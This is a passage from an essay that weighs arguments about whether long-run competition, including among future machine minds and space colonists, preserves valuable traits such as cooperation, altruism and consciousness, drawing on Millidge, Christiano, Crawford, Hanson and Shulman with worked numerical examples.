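*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander's examples make people too selfish. In one example, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anybody who refuses or complains. They all hate the rule, but each obeys for fear of the others. The paper replies that someone would eventually complain at a family dinner. The relatives would discover that they agreed and would not kill him, and word would spread between groups of friends until the rule collapsed. The rats could similarly divide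 their island into private plots. Some could then limit their offspring and keep gardens, as long as the others respected the boundaries.

This is a good description of people as they are. But over Alexander's long run, competitors could trade away even loyalty to relatives. A regime that rewarded informers would make the dinner dangerous, and a sect of rats that ignored boundaries would take the gardens. The reply relies on existing trust, so it works only if competition preserves that trust or creates more.

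### Competition as a source of values

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a talk in December 2025 that competition does create value. Humans and all their feelings came out of Malthusian competition, so he says something must be wrong with a model in which such competition destroys everything of value.

Millidge begins with diversity. The ocean contains a huge variety of plankton, although intense competition in an environment that is much the same everywhere might be expected to leave only the single best kind. He gives several reasons for this variety. Getting better at one thing brings smaller and smaller gains. An organism has limited energy, so being good at one task means being worse at another. Every successful species also creates openings for others, such as those that feed on it.

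Competition can preserve a mix of types when each type does worse as it becomes more common, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. In the standard example, "hawks" fight over food and "doves" share it. Suppose each meal is worth 4. Two doves get 2 each, and a hawk takes the whole 4 from a dove. When two hawks meet, injuries leave each with an average net loss of 3. Hawks do very well when they are rare because they nearly always meet doves, but they do worse as they become common and meet one another more often. The two types do equally well when 40 percent of the population are hawks, and selection keeps the mix there.

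At that point everyone averages 1.2, whereas a population of doves would average 2. So selection can preserve variety indefinitely and still leave everyone worse off. Millidge's plankton example is a good answer to the fear that competition makes everything the same, but we can learn little from it about whether the surviving variety includes anything worth having.

Millidge argues that competition often favours cooperation, because a group whose members help one another can beat the same number of individuals who fight among themselves. Affection and friendship hold such groups together. Play and curiosity lead animals to explore and learn. Anger leads members to punish cheats, and envy helps stop any one member from becoming too powerful. Many other mammals have some version of these feelings, so Millidge thinks they are not unique to humans. Cultures then build on them with ideas such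 as duty, charity and justice. He includes liberalism, which lets people with different beliefs trade and work together, and notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

Millidge also denies that slack, or freedom from competitive pressure, does much good. He thinks creatures without pressure mostly drift at random, and that most random changes make them worse even by their own standards. This is harder to accept, because Hanson lists spending on charity and medicine among the oddities of an unusually rich age, and many people would count that spending among the best things about it. Competition may explain why humans can care about strangers, but slack gives them the resources to act on that care.

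### When does cooperation win?

Cooperation does not always win, and Millidge lists the conditions under which he thinks values like ours evolve.

| Condition | What it does |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Lets a coalition restrain any single member |
| Positive-sum dealings | Gives both sides something to gain from trade |
| Cheating and deception that others can police | Gives loyalty, honesty and anger their use |
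| Memory and reputation | Makes today's cheat pay for it later |
| Good communication | Lets agents negotiate and organize |
| Limited computation | Makes general rules, such as not stealing, worth following |

Reputation matters because cheating can end future trade. For example, two neighbours might each gain 3 from every honest trade. Either could cheat once and gain 5, but the other would then never trade with them again. If the chance of another trade is always d, honest dealing brings an expected total of 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5 when d is above 40 percent. Agents that live for ever and remember everything should gain even more from honesty than people do, and Millidge expects machines to be better than humans at communicating and at checking one another's intentions.

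He also describes two ways the conditions may fail for machines. One agent might become so strong that a coalition could no longer restrain it, though he stresses that being more powerful than any other agent is very different from being more powerful than all of them together. Agents that each have a single fixed goal, such as one that wants only paper clips and another that wants only staplers, might also find much less to trade than people who want many things.

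Other failures would leave cooperation intact but make the feelings behind it unnecessary. If agents can read one another's minds, nobody can cheat, so loyalty is no longer needed. If they can merge, two agents may combine into one with a joint set of goals instead of learning to live together. If they have enough computing power, they can work out in each case whether betrayal would benefit them, and perhaps it never would. Millidge says there would still be something like a civilization, but its members would not have values in the sense that moral philosophers mean.

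A reader of the talk pressed this point by distinguishing caring about a friend from acting like one because it is useful. People easily drop habits they keep only for their usefulness. A child who asks his parents for lifts stops asking when he grows up and no longer needs them. If future agents cooperate only out of habit or calculation, they will abandon their allies as soon as cooperation stops being useful. The reader wants real friendship to exist in the distant future and sees no reason competition would preserve it. Millidge largely agreed. He answered that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but that this depends on the circumstances. He added that future cooperation need not include humans or lead to values we would think good.

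Millidge's own forecast shows how a society might cooperate very well and still contain little of value. Human empires stay limited in size partly because generals rebel and officials keep the taxes. An AI ruler could avoid much of this by sending out copies of itself. Millidge suggests that minds might then combine into "super-minds", as single cells once combined into animals. Members of a super-mind could specialize as narrowly as a liver cell, which doesn't have to do everything for itself as a bacterium does. He finds the prospect exciting, but a mind as specialized as that is very close to one of Bostrom's rented modules. Bostrom's uninhabited economy could also be highly cooperative, with every module doing its job and none cheating.

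### How good is the evidence from our own past?

Human history shows that intense competition can produce minds that love and play, so competition doesn't always destroy these traits. This is the most valuable part of Millidge's case. But human history doesn't show how often competition produces such traits, or whether it preserves them once conditions change.

Bostrom warns against reading too much into past success. Suppose life dies out on 99.9 percent of the planets where it appears, before anyone there can wonder about its origins. Those who do wonder will all live on planets where life survived. They would see a long record of progress whether progress was nearly certain or extremely rare, so they can't tell which is true from the record alone.

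His argument concerns intelligence, and affection is slightly different. An intelligent species without affection could also ask where competition leads, so not every observer would find that competition had produced affection. But we chose affection as the test because we have it. A species that evolved other feelings would probably treasure those and also conclude that competition produces what matters. One commenter on Millidge's talk suggested that evolution could have given tool-using omnivores social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. If so, the fact that competition made creatures who approve of themselves is weak evidence that it will make creatures we would approve of.

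The larger difficulty is that our ancestors couldn't copy skills, inspect minds or edit their own desires. Suppose, for example, that an animal spends a share p of its time playing and the rest working, and that play teaches it skills, so its output is (1 − p)(1 + 2p). Output is highest when it plays for a quarter of the time, at 1.125 compared with 1 for an animal that never plays, so selection would make such animals playful. Now suppose they can copy the same skills from a library without giving up any working time, so that output becomes 1.5(1 − p). Any play then lowers output, and selection would gradually remove the taste for it.

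The two cases differ only in whether play is the best way to learn or a more efficient way exists. Audits might similarly replace display, mind-reading might replace trust, and rented modules might replace whole minds. How much of human life survives competition depends largely on how many of the activities we value have more efficient substitutes, and evolution never tested most of the substitutes that advanced technology might offer.

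*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* points out that evolution is blind, whereas people can foresee a problem and act. Foresight helps with threats such as asteroids, but it would also make it easier to remove feelings that are a competitive disadvantage. Natural selection has to change a brain in small steps, each of which must work, and this may protect traits that are linked to useful ones. An engineer who wanted a worker without grief could try to remove grief directly and, if that also weakened loyalty, look for another source of loyalty.

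Some things may have no substitute. Curiosity, for example, may be such an efficient way to learn that all capable minds have something like it. But the evidence from our past is mostly about creatures with bodies, childhoods and private thoughts, so it becomes weaker the more of these a future mind lacks.

### Does cooperation protect the weak?

In the example of the neighbours, each kept the other honest by threatening to stop trading. Suppose instead that one of them is strong enough to seize the other's land. Seizing it brings him 5 at once and then 4 a year from farming it, while trade brings 3 a year. He does better by taking the land, however certain he is that they will meet again. Reputation could still restrain him if other strong neighbours would punish him for it, but they would need some reason to care.

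In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) expects cooperation among powerful agents to persist and even increase under competition, because it makes them more successful. He is unsure whether agents will still have compassion for those who can offer nothing in return, such as animals or simple suffering programs inside larger machines. If Hanson is right that Malthusian conditions will return, Tomasik thinks this compassion will probably fade and will have been a brief anomaly among a few vertebrates in a long history of egoism.

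Human history supports his distinction. One reader of Millidge's talk accepted that competition had made humans of similar power cooperate, but found humans' treatment of other species discouraging. Human cooperation often makes things worse for those species. A well-organized fishing fleet, for example, catches more fish.

*Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* offers a more hopeful view, treating the growth of a population up to its limit as the same process as supply rising to meet demand. Dogs, for example, are both animals that evolved to live with humans and a product that people want. Similarly, machines competing for human customers would make those customers very rich, provided that property rights hold. The essay adds that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning some work they give up relatively little to do.

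Comparative advantage ensures that both sides can gain from some trade, but not that the weaker side earns enough to live on. Humans who own nothing could have a comparative advantage and still face Hanson's wage of a dollar an hour. For those who do own something, the argument depends on the strong being willing to respect property rights. The essay concedes that none of this matters if the machines kill us and take our possessions.

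Dogs show that the weak can prosper when the strong happen to like them, but that protection is narrow. The essayist would object to killing fifty dogs to make room for fifty language models, but would probably accept killing fifty fruit flies.

Uncertainty could provide broader protection. Powerful agents who don't know which of them will later fall behind have a selfish reason to agree now on rules that protect whoever does. Millidge mentions a related idea, the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", under which people choose rules without knowing their own position in society. An agreement between powerful agents could protect former equals for a very long time. It would not protect creatures that none of those agents could become, and most animals have always been in that position.

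### What might a locust world contain?

Carlsmith thinks people may be underrating the harshest case, a world that constantly selects for agents with locust values, partly because the word "locust" prejudices them. The usual guess is that such a world would be worthless, because competition would eliminate consciousness and joy and leave one optimized strategy repeated everywhere. It could also be worse than worthless if it contained a great deal of suffering.

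To spread through space, such agents have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so at least some of them must be highly intelligent. A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that one superintelligence could release a mindless blight in each galaxy. Carlsmith replied that a blight would struggle against intelligent rivals, but granted that mindless forms might succeed in some settings, as viruses do.

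Whether other things we value survive competition depends on how closely they are tied to competence. Consciousness may have the closest tie. Perhaps any agent that models the world and itself well enough is conscious to some degree, in which case competition could not remove consciousness without also removing abilities that help agents win. Carlsmith regards this as an open question. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants, but he finds that link more doubtful. Some people hope that efficient things are beautiful, as a gazelle is, but he doesn't find missiles very beautiful and thinks factories are only "okay". Locusts would also find cooperation useful, though he notes that this gives them no reason to be kind to the weak. Agents might also produce endless variety as they kept adapting to one another.

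His doubts come from a general worry that even a close connection between power and goodness may break when selection for power becomes strong enough. In the example of play, more play meant more output until it took up a quarter of the animal's time. Beyond that point, more play reduced output, and the library ended the connection altogether.

At the other extreme, the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin saw evolution as a movement towards God, in which complexity, consciousness and love grow together. Carlsmith rejects this view. He compares a locust world to nature today, which some people love and others find appalling. He concludes that the chance of unrestrained competition turning out really badly is high enough that nobody should simply let it happen.

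The most promising possibility, that consciousness comes with competence, is not clearly good news. It would rule out Bostrom's mindless economy, but not his world of drudgery or a world of pain. On the total view, a galaxy full of conscious agents with lives below the neutral level is worse than one full of unfeeling machines. A future of competent, conscious agents could therefore be better or worse than a mindless one, depending on whether their lives are good.

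### Would ending competition end suffering?

Tomasik traces suffering to competition. Some organisms gained an advantage by learning during their lifetimes instead of relying on fixed instincts, and they learned from pain what to avoid. Later, some could imagine events that had not happened. They could learn that a cliff was dangerous without falling off it, but they could also suffer from fear.

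Tomasik doubts that a world without Darwinian competition would be free of suffering. A single authority with full control of the future might simulate evolving life, perhaps out of curiosity, and so repeat the misery of Earth's past on an astronomical scale. It might also use learning programs that suffer when they make mistakes. Suffering seems to him important for learning quickly, whether or not the learner has rivals. But a society without rivals would be under less pressure to learn as fast as possible, so it could use gentler methods. On balance, he would be more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, though he thinks it would still be far from ideal.

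This weakens premise 2 as a reason to prefer control, because a future without competition might also contain a great deal of suffering. Suppose a gentle learning program takes 5 percent more computing power than a painful one. Under strict competition, those who use the gentle program may lose out to those who use the painful one. An authority without rivals can easily spare the extra computing power, but it will do so only if it cares about what happens inside its programs.

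## Does selection favour people who care about the far future?

On the value-based account, competition matters because it determines whose values end up controlling the resources. Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good* is an early and optimistic paper on this question, arguing that competition rewards people for caring about the distant future and doesn't punish them for caring about others. If he is right, altruists could gain influence over a long period of competition.

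### Two stories about a good future

Christiano starts with two stories about why the future might go well. In the first, people whose lives are worth living look after their own interests and bargain with one another, which creates a world that is good to live in. In the second, some people want to make the world good in general and use their influence to do so. Someone who believes the first story will want effective governments, efficient markets and people who know what makes them happy, while a believer in the second will care more about what future people value and how much power altruists hold.

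Christiano puts more weight on the second story, partly because selfish people have little reason to create as many happy people as their resources could support. Self-interest also wouldn't ensure that each new generation is capable of happiness. Minds that craved survival but felt no joy would have no selfish reason to change themselves. He can see only two ways to avoid such outcomes: either some law of nature makes productive minds happy, which he finds implausible, or people coordinate.

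He suspects that altruists would produce most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1 percent of its resources. That would require a unit of resources to do more than 99 times as much good in their hands as in anyone else's. This is possible if everyone else leaves the universe nearly empty of happy people, but much less likely if others raise large, happy families for reasons of their own.

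### Why selection would favour patience

Christiano begins his argument about selection by pointing out that people with very different aims all need to survive and gather resources first. Writers now call a stronger version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. But evolution has produced many selfish creatures, so he has to explain why he expects the future to be so different.

One explanation is that animals act on drives that work over short distances and times, rather than planning backwards from distant goals. The drives that spread were those that happened to make animals multiply. Christiano sees something similar in organizations, where those that value growth for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that want it only as a means find it hard to expand without compromising their values.

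The other explanation is that people can't pass on their values reliably. Children form their own values, and a donor who sets up a foundation to last for generations has to hire from the people available, so the foundation's aims slowly drift back towards theirs. Selection can act only on what one generation passes to the next, so it has had little effect on people's long-range aims.

Both obstacles would disappear if people could build machines or organizations that plan for the long run and keep their aims. Each generation would then decide what the next would be like, and those who cared most about the future would put the most effort into shaping it. Patient investors would save more and grow richer. People who wanted to influence the future might have more children. Politicians who cared about government a century from now would use their influence to shape it instead of to win today.

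Christiano writes that "what natural selection selects for is patience," and he considers this one of the most solid features of an uncertain future. Preferences about what happens to oneself in the near term die out. A selfish person who lived for ever and planned accordingly might do as well as an altruist.

Last, Christiano argues that people's wishes for the distant future are mostly kind, once we set aside what they want for themselves soon. He thinks people usually want their considered values to prevail over their hasty ones, and few want to use a large share of civilization's resources for themselves. Their concern for others tends to widen once they have met their own basic needs. He guesses that a bargain among everyone's long-term wishes would produce a world perhaps ten times worse than his ideal, by his standards, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits that his evidence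 comes mostly from academics and intellectuals.

### An example with investors

Suppose patient altruists own 1 percent of the world's wealth, and everyone earns 4 percent a year on their investments. The altruists spend 1 percent of their wealth each year and reinvest the rest, so it grows at 3 percent. Everyone else spends 2 percent, so their wealth grows at 2 percent.

| Years | Altruists' share of wealth |
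|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.6% |
| 200 | 6.6% |
| 300 | 16% |
| 470 | 50% |
| 700 | 90% |
| 940 | 99% |

The others start with 99 times as much, and the ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.03/1.02 each year, so the two sides are equal after ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02) years, or about 471. Altruists who started with a millionth of the world's wealth would reach half in about 1,400 years. The result does not depend on rapid growth continuing, which physical limits rule out. If altruists started with 1 percent of the wealth and theirs grew at 1 percent a year while everyone else's stayed constant, they would reach half in about 460 years.

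Frank Ramsey made a similar conjecture in 1928, that patient households would eventually own all of a society's capital. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved this for a model economy in which households cannot borrow. After some finite time, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others have only their wages. Those wages matter today, when most people live on them, but would matter much less if they fell to subsistence, as Hanson expects.

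Whether the theorem holds depends on who enters the economy. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* studies a model where the population grows because newcomers keep arriving with no wealth. In some cases the most patient people still end up with all the capital, but in others less patient people keep some of it permanently.

Real fortunes can also be lost. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *a rational altruist punch in the stomach* points out that the law resists funds meant to last forever and that very large fortunes attract predators. He says the Catholic Church once owned about a quarter of England and lost it to expropriation. If the altruists' fund had a 0.5 percent chance each year of losing everything, it would have less than a 10 percent chance of lasting 470 years. Many separate funds with the same risk would do better, because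 the survivors would keep growing, but the risk would still cut their combined advantage by about half, and a risk of 1 percent a year would eliminate it.

### Patient people with terrible aims

The investor calculation does not depend on altruism. If the patient 1 percent belonged to a sect that wanted everyone in the universe to worship its founder, the sect would also own half of all wealth after 471 years. If the sect and the altruists each started with 1 percent and saved equally, their shares would stay equal and each would approach half of the total.

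This is the main objection to Christiano in Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering. Crawford calls anyone who cares strongly about the distant future a "longtermist", whatever he wants to happen there. Religious zealots, Nazis and Maoists all qualify. He models the competition with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

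dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate across all groups. A group's share rises as long as the group spreads faster than average, and a group that always spreads faster than its only rival eventually replaces it.

If the only groups are short-sighted people and longtermists with good values, the equation supports Christiano's conclusion. Crawford then adds fanatics. The good longtermists start at 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. One group of fanatics starts at 0.2 percent and spreads at 1.8, while everyone else spreads at 1. The good longtermists' share rises at first because most of the population is short-sighted and spreads more slowly. It peaks at just over 20 percent, then falls as the fanatics take over.

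Crawford doesn't think one fanatical group will spread faster for ever. Such movements often rise quickly and then collapse, which may help their steadier rivals. He gives an example in which good longtermists start at 5 percent of the population and always spread at a rate of 1.5. Everyone else belongs to fanatical groups that take turns spreading at 2 and spread at only 0.8 the rest of the time. Some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the good longtermists, but the longtermists still come to outnumber the fanatics because each fanatical group has a lower average rate. With ten fanatical groups, that average is only 0.92.

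He considers two reasons why good values might spread faster in the long run. Impartial concern for others has a natural appeal, and people who hold such values today tend to be closer to new technology. But fanaticism has often spread rapidly in times of fear, when it offers simple answers and a strong group to belong to. Fanatics can also learn to use new technology, and would be less hesitant to use it ruthlessly.

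Christiano argues, in partial reply, that wanting your own nation or species to flourish isn't very different from wanting everybody to flourish. A nationalist who filled a galaxy with happy compatriots would have created a galaxy of happy people. This argument works quite well for people who favour their own group, but not for people who want their enemies to suffer or who would forbid their descendants to question a doctrine.

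Christiano also expects people's values to turn out fairly similar after reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a reason to doubt this. People with very different outlooks now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but these goods help people pursue almost any goal. Two patients may both want to live to ninety, one to enjoy life and the other to convert unbelievers. While they are ill, both will want good hospitals, but that is little evidence that they would use a galaxy in the same way.

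Christiano argues that a few determined altruists are important, but his argument is also a reason to worry about small groups of fanatics. If altruists can create most of the world's value with 1 percent of its resources, a group equally devoted to something terrible might do comparable harm with the same share.

### Influence without concern

Even with no fanatics, people who care about the future may not be the ones who shape it. Crawford thinks good longtermists have more reason than others to avoid drastic and irreversible steps, because they give more weight to the stakes, know how little anyone can foresee, and suspect that their own values may be mistaken. Someone who wants power for the next five years has fewer such worries, and may still build institutions that last for centuries.

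Christiano discussed this kind of rival with a reader of his post. He thought that a competitor who can't reason about the future is weak in the long run, and could win only through an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. That is a good answer if the contest goes on for ever, but Crawford's cautious longtermists are worried about the kind of steps that could end it early. In the investor example, the altruists still have less than 7 percent of the world's wealth after two centuries, so patience will have gained them very little if anyone seizes permanent control by then.

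Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, finds that less patient funders gain another advantage by spending first. He models funders who all value a shared good but differ in how much they discount the future. In the simplest cases, the most patient funders spend nothing early on and the less patient spend nothing later. Patient altruists who follow this pattern leave the early decisions to other people, which is a serious mistake if those decisions are the ones that last.

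The same reader also suggested that people might learn to build agents that keep their values over time, but that these agents would be too inefficient to survive competition with other designs. Christiano's original argument assumes that keeping its values puts an agent at little competitive disadvantage. He conceded that he hadn't addressed how values might change in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence. He thought it more likely than not that people would handle this well, but was less than 90 percent confident.

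Good values might also fail to produce good results. Crawford notes that longtermists in sole control of advanced AI could fail to give it their values, or could succeed and later regret the values they chose. They might also meet hostile aliens. He thinks fanatics are less likely to make the future good by accident than longtermists are to make it bad, because a future can go badly in many ways and well in only a few. Christiano would probably accept much of this, since he calls the transition an important thing to work on. But the argument from selection concerns only how long people are willing to wait, so it gives no reason to expect that patient people will also be competent.

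### Why long views are still rare

If competition favours patience, patience should already be common after billions of years of competition. Hanson (2018), in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, looks for signs of this and finds few. His best evidence is that investment returns have long been much higher than economic growth rates. A nation or religion with a long view could buy future influence cheaply by saving, so he asks why none saves more.

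In the investor example, investments pay 4 percent at the start, but total wealth grows at about 2 percent because impatient owners spend the difference. By the time the altruists own nearly everything, wealth grows at almost 3 percent and the gap has halved. A persistently wide gap between returns and growth therefore suggests that patient owners have not taken over.

Hanson thinks genes may partly explain impatience. He draws on *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, by the anthropologist Rogers. A child shares only half of a parent's genes, so selection favours a parent's sacrifice that benefits the child a generation later only if the child gains more than twice what the parent loses. Doubling once a generation is about 2 percent growth a year, so Rogers predicts that long-term interest rates, after inflation, should be near that figure. A reader of Hanson's post thought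 ageing was the main reason for impatience, since there is less point in saving for a self who will be old.

Natural selection has apparently made people impatient, but both explanations for this rely on features that future minds might lack. A mind that copies itself exactly shares everything with its copy, so Rogers's factor of two becomes one, and a mind that doesn't age lacks that reason to discount its own later years. Rogers's theory is therefore consistent with Christiano's forecast, since selection could produce patience in such minds.

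Hanson also thinks human planning is unreliable. Very large projects usually take longer, cost more and deliver less than their planners promised. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he suggests that planners have poor incentives. A failed five-year plan can ruin a planner's career, but a planner can earn a comfortable living from a fifty-year plan and retire before it fails. Cultures may have learned not to trust such long-term plans or the people who would manage the money. Hanson prefers the explanation that cultures are still learning how to plan and have succeeded only in particular areas.

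The clearest of those areas is religious and ideological recruitment. Movements spend heavily on teaching the young, winning converts and keeping members, and most of the benefits come much later. This supports Christiano's claim that a long view can be an advantage. It also strengthens Crawford's objection, because the movements he worries about are among the groups that have best learned to invest in the distant future.

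In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson argues that the longer a person's view, the more they should think about competition. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work and meals and spend the day on art and love, but someone who cares about the next decade has to earn a living and keep friends. Similarly, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year but not several decades. Yet Hanson finds that most people who claim to take a long view argue about what they want and assume that somebody will keep competition under control. He suspects they are mainly displaying their values to friends.

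One of Christiano's readers gave a better argument for not planning for strong competition. If it leads to the same result whatever anyone does now, people should concentrate on the futures they can still influence. This follows only if today's values make no difference under strong competition, which Christiano denies.

Christiano infers people's long-term wishes largely from what they say, which is a problem if Hanson is even partly right about display. Christiano himself notes that reasoning about the far future tends to produce socially praiseworthy answers. But competition rewards people who actually save, recruit and plan, and they may not be the people who express the most generous wishes.

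Hanson still expects competition to favour organizations that plan far ahead, until they eventually dominate. He would welcome this, because he thinks neglect of the distant future is perhaps the world's biggest problem today. He accepts that such organizations might fight over which direction to take and might not share the preferences of humans alive at the time. That gives him pause, but he fears that insisting on ordinary human preferences would mean neglecting the future for ever. His enthusiasm seems too strong, because an organization could plan brilliantly over ten thousand years for something worthless, and a neglected future might easily be better than the one it planned.

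### What do the patient do with their winnings?

Hanson is enthusiastic about long views, but his forecast of the values evolution will produce is less encouraging. Like Bostrom, he thinks evolution could produce a direct desire for descendants, and he predicts in *On Evolved Values* that our descendants will eventually know that this is simply what they value. A creature that wants descendants directly can more easily work out what to do in a changing environment.

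Hanson applies this to altruism. If someone builds a useful bridge, and the effort leaves his family or community with fewer descendants than its rivals, fewer people in the future will be inclined to build bridges. Hanson asks whether civilization is better off with more such acts now and fewer later.

Christiano's patient altruist could accept this reasoning and postpone the bridge. But on a value-based account he has to spend eventually, or his saving will have achieved nothing.

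Altruists can spend money without losing their share of wealth. Suppose the altruists in the example reach half of all wealth and then raise their spending from 1 percent a year to 2 percent, the same as everyone else. Their wealth now grows as fast as everyone else's, so they keep their half indefinitely. Selection depends only on how much each group spends, not on whether the money goes to themselves or to making the world better. If the altruists instead spent 3 percent a year, they would fall back to 1 percent of all wealth in about another 470 years.

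How much altruists can spend on doing good without falling behind therefore depends on their thriftiest rival. If they spend 2 percent and a rival spends only 1 percent, they will slowly lose ground. To keep up with a rival who has locust values, they must give up nearly all the spending they were saving for. Hanson allows that some arrangements might make the pursuit of descendants serve other values too, but he thinks such arrangements would be hard to maintain for long.

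Christiano is right that competition need not favour selfishness, and this removes one of the most common reasons for accepting premise 2. But selection for patience can favour people with almost any aim, as long as they are willing to wait for it. Whether those who outlast the others are good depends on what patient people wanted to begin with, and on whether good aims are harder to keep than bad ones.

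## Can good values keep their share in a race for resources?

Altruists who face a rival with locust values have to put off nearly everything they want until the contest is over. Waiting makes sense only if the contest ends and leaves resources to use. Both conditions are hard to meet in a race to settle the universe, because nobody can police a frontier that moves at close to the speed of light, and the quickest way to reach the next star may be to use up the current one.

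### Why the fastest colonists keep nothing

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines a wave of colonization that has spread for so long that only the fastest colonists remain at its front. They travel in craft called "seeds". Each seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, builds a colony from local materials and later launches more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis. Colonies differ in what they want, and each passes its wants on to the colonies it founds.

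Hanson's main result is that a colony at the front launches seeds of which, on average, exactly one survives to found another colony. If two survived, the colony could have sent its seeds faster or farther, lost half of them and still replaced itself. Colonists who did that would pull ahead and leave the others behind the front. Nobody can overtake a group that has already turned its whole surplus into speed. A colony may therefore take over an entire star and launch a million seeds, yet live at subsistence because it only just replaces itself.

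In the model, colonists would also put far more resources into each seed for a small improvement. Suppose the risk of hitting something is the same for every light-year, and one seed in a trillion survives the journey. Halving that risk raises the chance of survival to one in a million, and halving it again raises it to one in a thousand. A colony would gain from the first halving even if each seed then took almost a million times as many resources to make.

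Colonists who fall behind the front through bad luck don't settle down either, because selection has favoured those who try to catch up. Resources that take a long time to exploit are useless to people in a hurry, so the colonists use up what is easiest to exploit and leave much of the rest, with almost nobody there to use it. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

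In an email exchange with Wei Dai in March 1998, Hanson explained why enforcing a slower pace would be hard. Colonists at the front already move at the highest speed they can sustain, so the effort needed to catch someone who slips ahead rises roughly exponentially with the lead. Wei Dai then suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions. Hanson doubted that the interiors would escape this pressure for long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

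### What stays behind

Ten years later Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, described life at the front as hard and without luxuries, though he thought colonists could still find happiness in it. The section "Staying Behind" makes the prospect much less bleak. A colony that launches its seeds can keep back a tiny fraction of its capital and leave a few colonists to develop the oasis. Even if only a few colonies do this, the colonists who stay can later resettle the empty oases nearby. They can also keep their oases, because interstellar travel takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed oasis uses more than it yields.

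Keeping some resources back slows a colony's expansion only slightly. Suppose a colony could launch a million seeds, of which one would survive, but it keeps back a thousandth of its resources and launches 999,000. To still have one survivor on average, it must choose a slightly nearer target. If the risk per light-year is constant, the journey shortens by a fraction of 0.001/ln(1,000,000), or about 7 parts in 100,000, and the colony's speed of expansion falls by no more than that. Its descendants would finish crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide at most 7 light-years behind those of a colony that kept nothing back. After a billion light-years, the gap could be 70,000 light-years.

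Hanson expects that for a long time after the wave passes, a region will reflect whatever habits the front colonists happened to have for staying put. He calls these habits "somewhat arbitrary", because selection at the front works against them only weakly and does nothing to shape them. So colonists who intend to build something good behind the front have a real chance to do so, but no better a chance than those who intend to build something worthless. Over great enough distances, both groups lose the front to colonists who leave nothing behind.

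Hanson's forecast assumes that technology has stopped improving, that neighbouring oases gain little by working together, and that no central power coordinates the colonists. He thinks there is at least a 5 percent chance that these assumptions will hold for at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman asked how much a civilization loses by caring about anything besides speed. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to colonize an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and produce little welfare or negative welfare. If the Locusts were certain to win nearly everything, there would be little point in trying to save the rest. But if the two civilizations split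 the universe evenly and wasted nothing, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it to themselves.

Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts. They could do almost everything the Locusts did, expanding at nearly the maximum speed until they reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then turn their resources to welfare.

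The Eudaimonians' one handicap is that their probes must carry instructions about what to do at the end. Shulman reasoned that any self-copying probe needs star charts, a vast library of technology and a mind able to run a complicated expedition, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to produce welfare eventually might add one part in a billion. They could be shorter still if they only required the probe to obey later orders sent out behind the frontier.

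Data is also only a small part of a probe, which needs engines, shielding and equipment for building factories. Shulman therefore guessed that the instructions might slow travel by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years at close to the speed of light, the Eudaimonians would arrive less than four days after the Locusts. The spacing of stars, a meteorite or a nearby supernova would matter far more.

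Extra speed may require burning resources as well as carrying less. Shulman's examples include taking apart whole solar systems to build rockets, and dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that would help the frontier move a trillionth faster. The Eudaimonians would copy any such measure that noticeably increased speed, since reaching more galaxies first would eventually mean more good lives. As the universe filled up, each measure would win fewer new places, and the Eudaimonians would stop, since they would have no reason to burn the last places they reached.

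Hanson accepted the argument in a comment, with two conditions. The good colonists must control a large share of the frontier at the start, and they must be patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else until their resources can no longer affect the competition. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

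### How large a handicap is too large?

The argument depends on the race ending. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster and faster, so probes can reach only a limited region. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the region's radius at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years. Shulman acknowledged that any handicap would eventually decide the race if the region were unlimited.

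Suppose the two home worlds are ten light-years apart, both sides launch on the same day, and every star goes to whoever gets there first. If one side is a fraction p slower than the other, the stars it reaches first fill a sphere with a radius of about 5/p light-years.

| Speed penalty | Gap after 10 billion light-years | Radius of the slower side's territory | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
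| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 5 trillion light-years | almost half |
| 1 in a billion | 10 light-years | 5 billion light-years | about 4% |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 light-years | 5 million light-years | almost nothing |
| 1% | 100 million light-years | 500 light-years | almost nothing |

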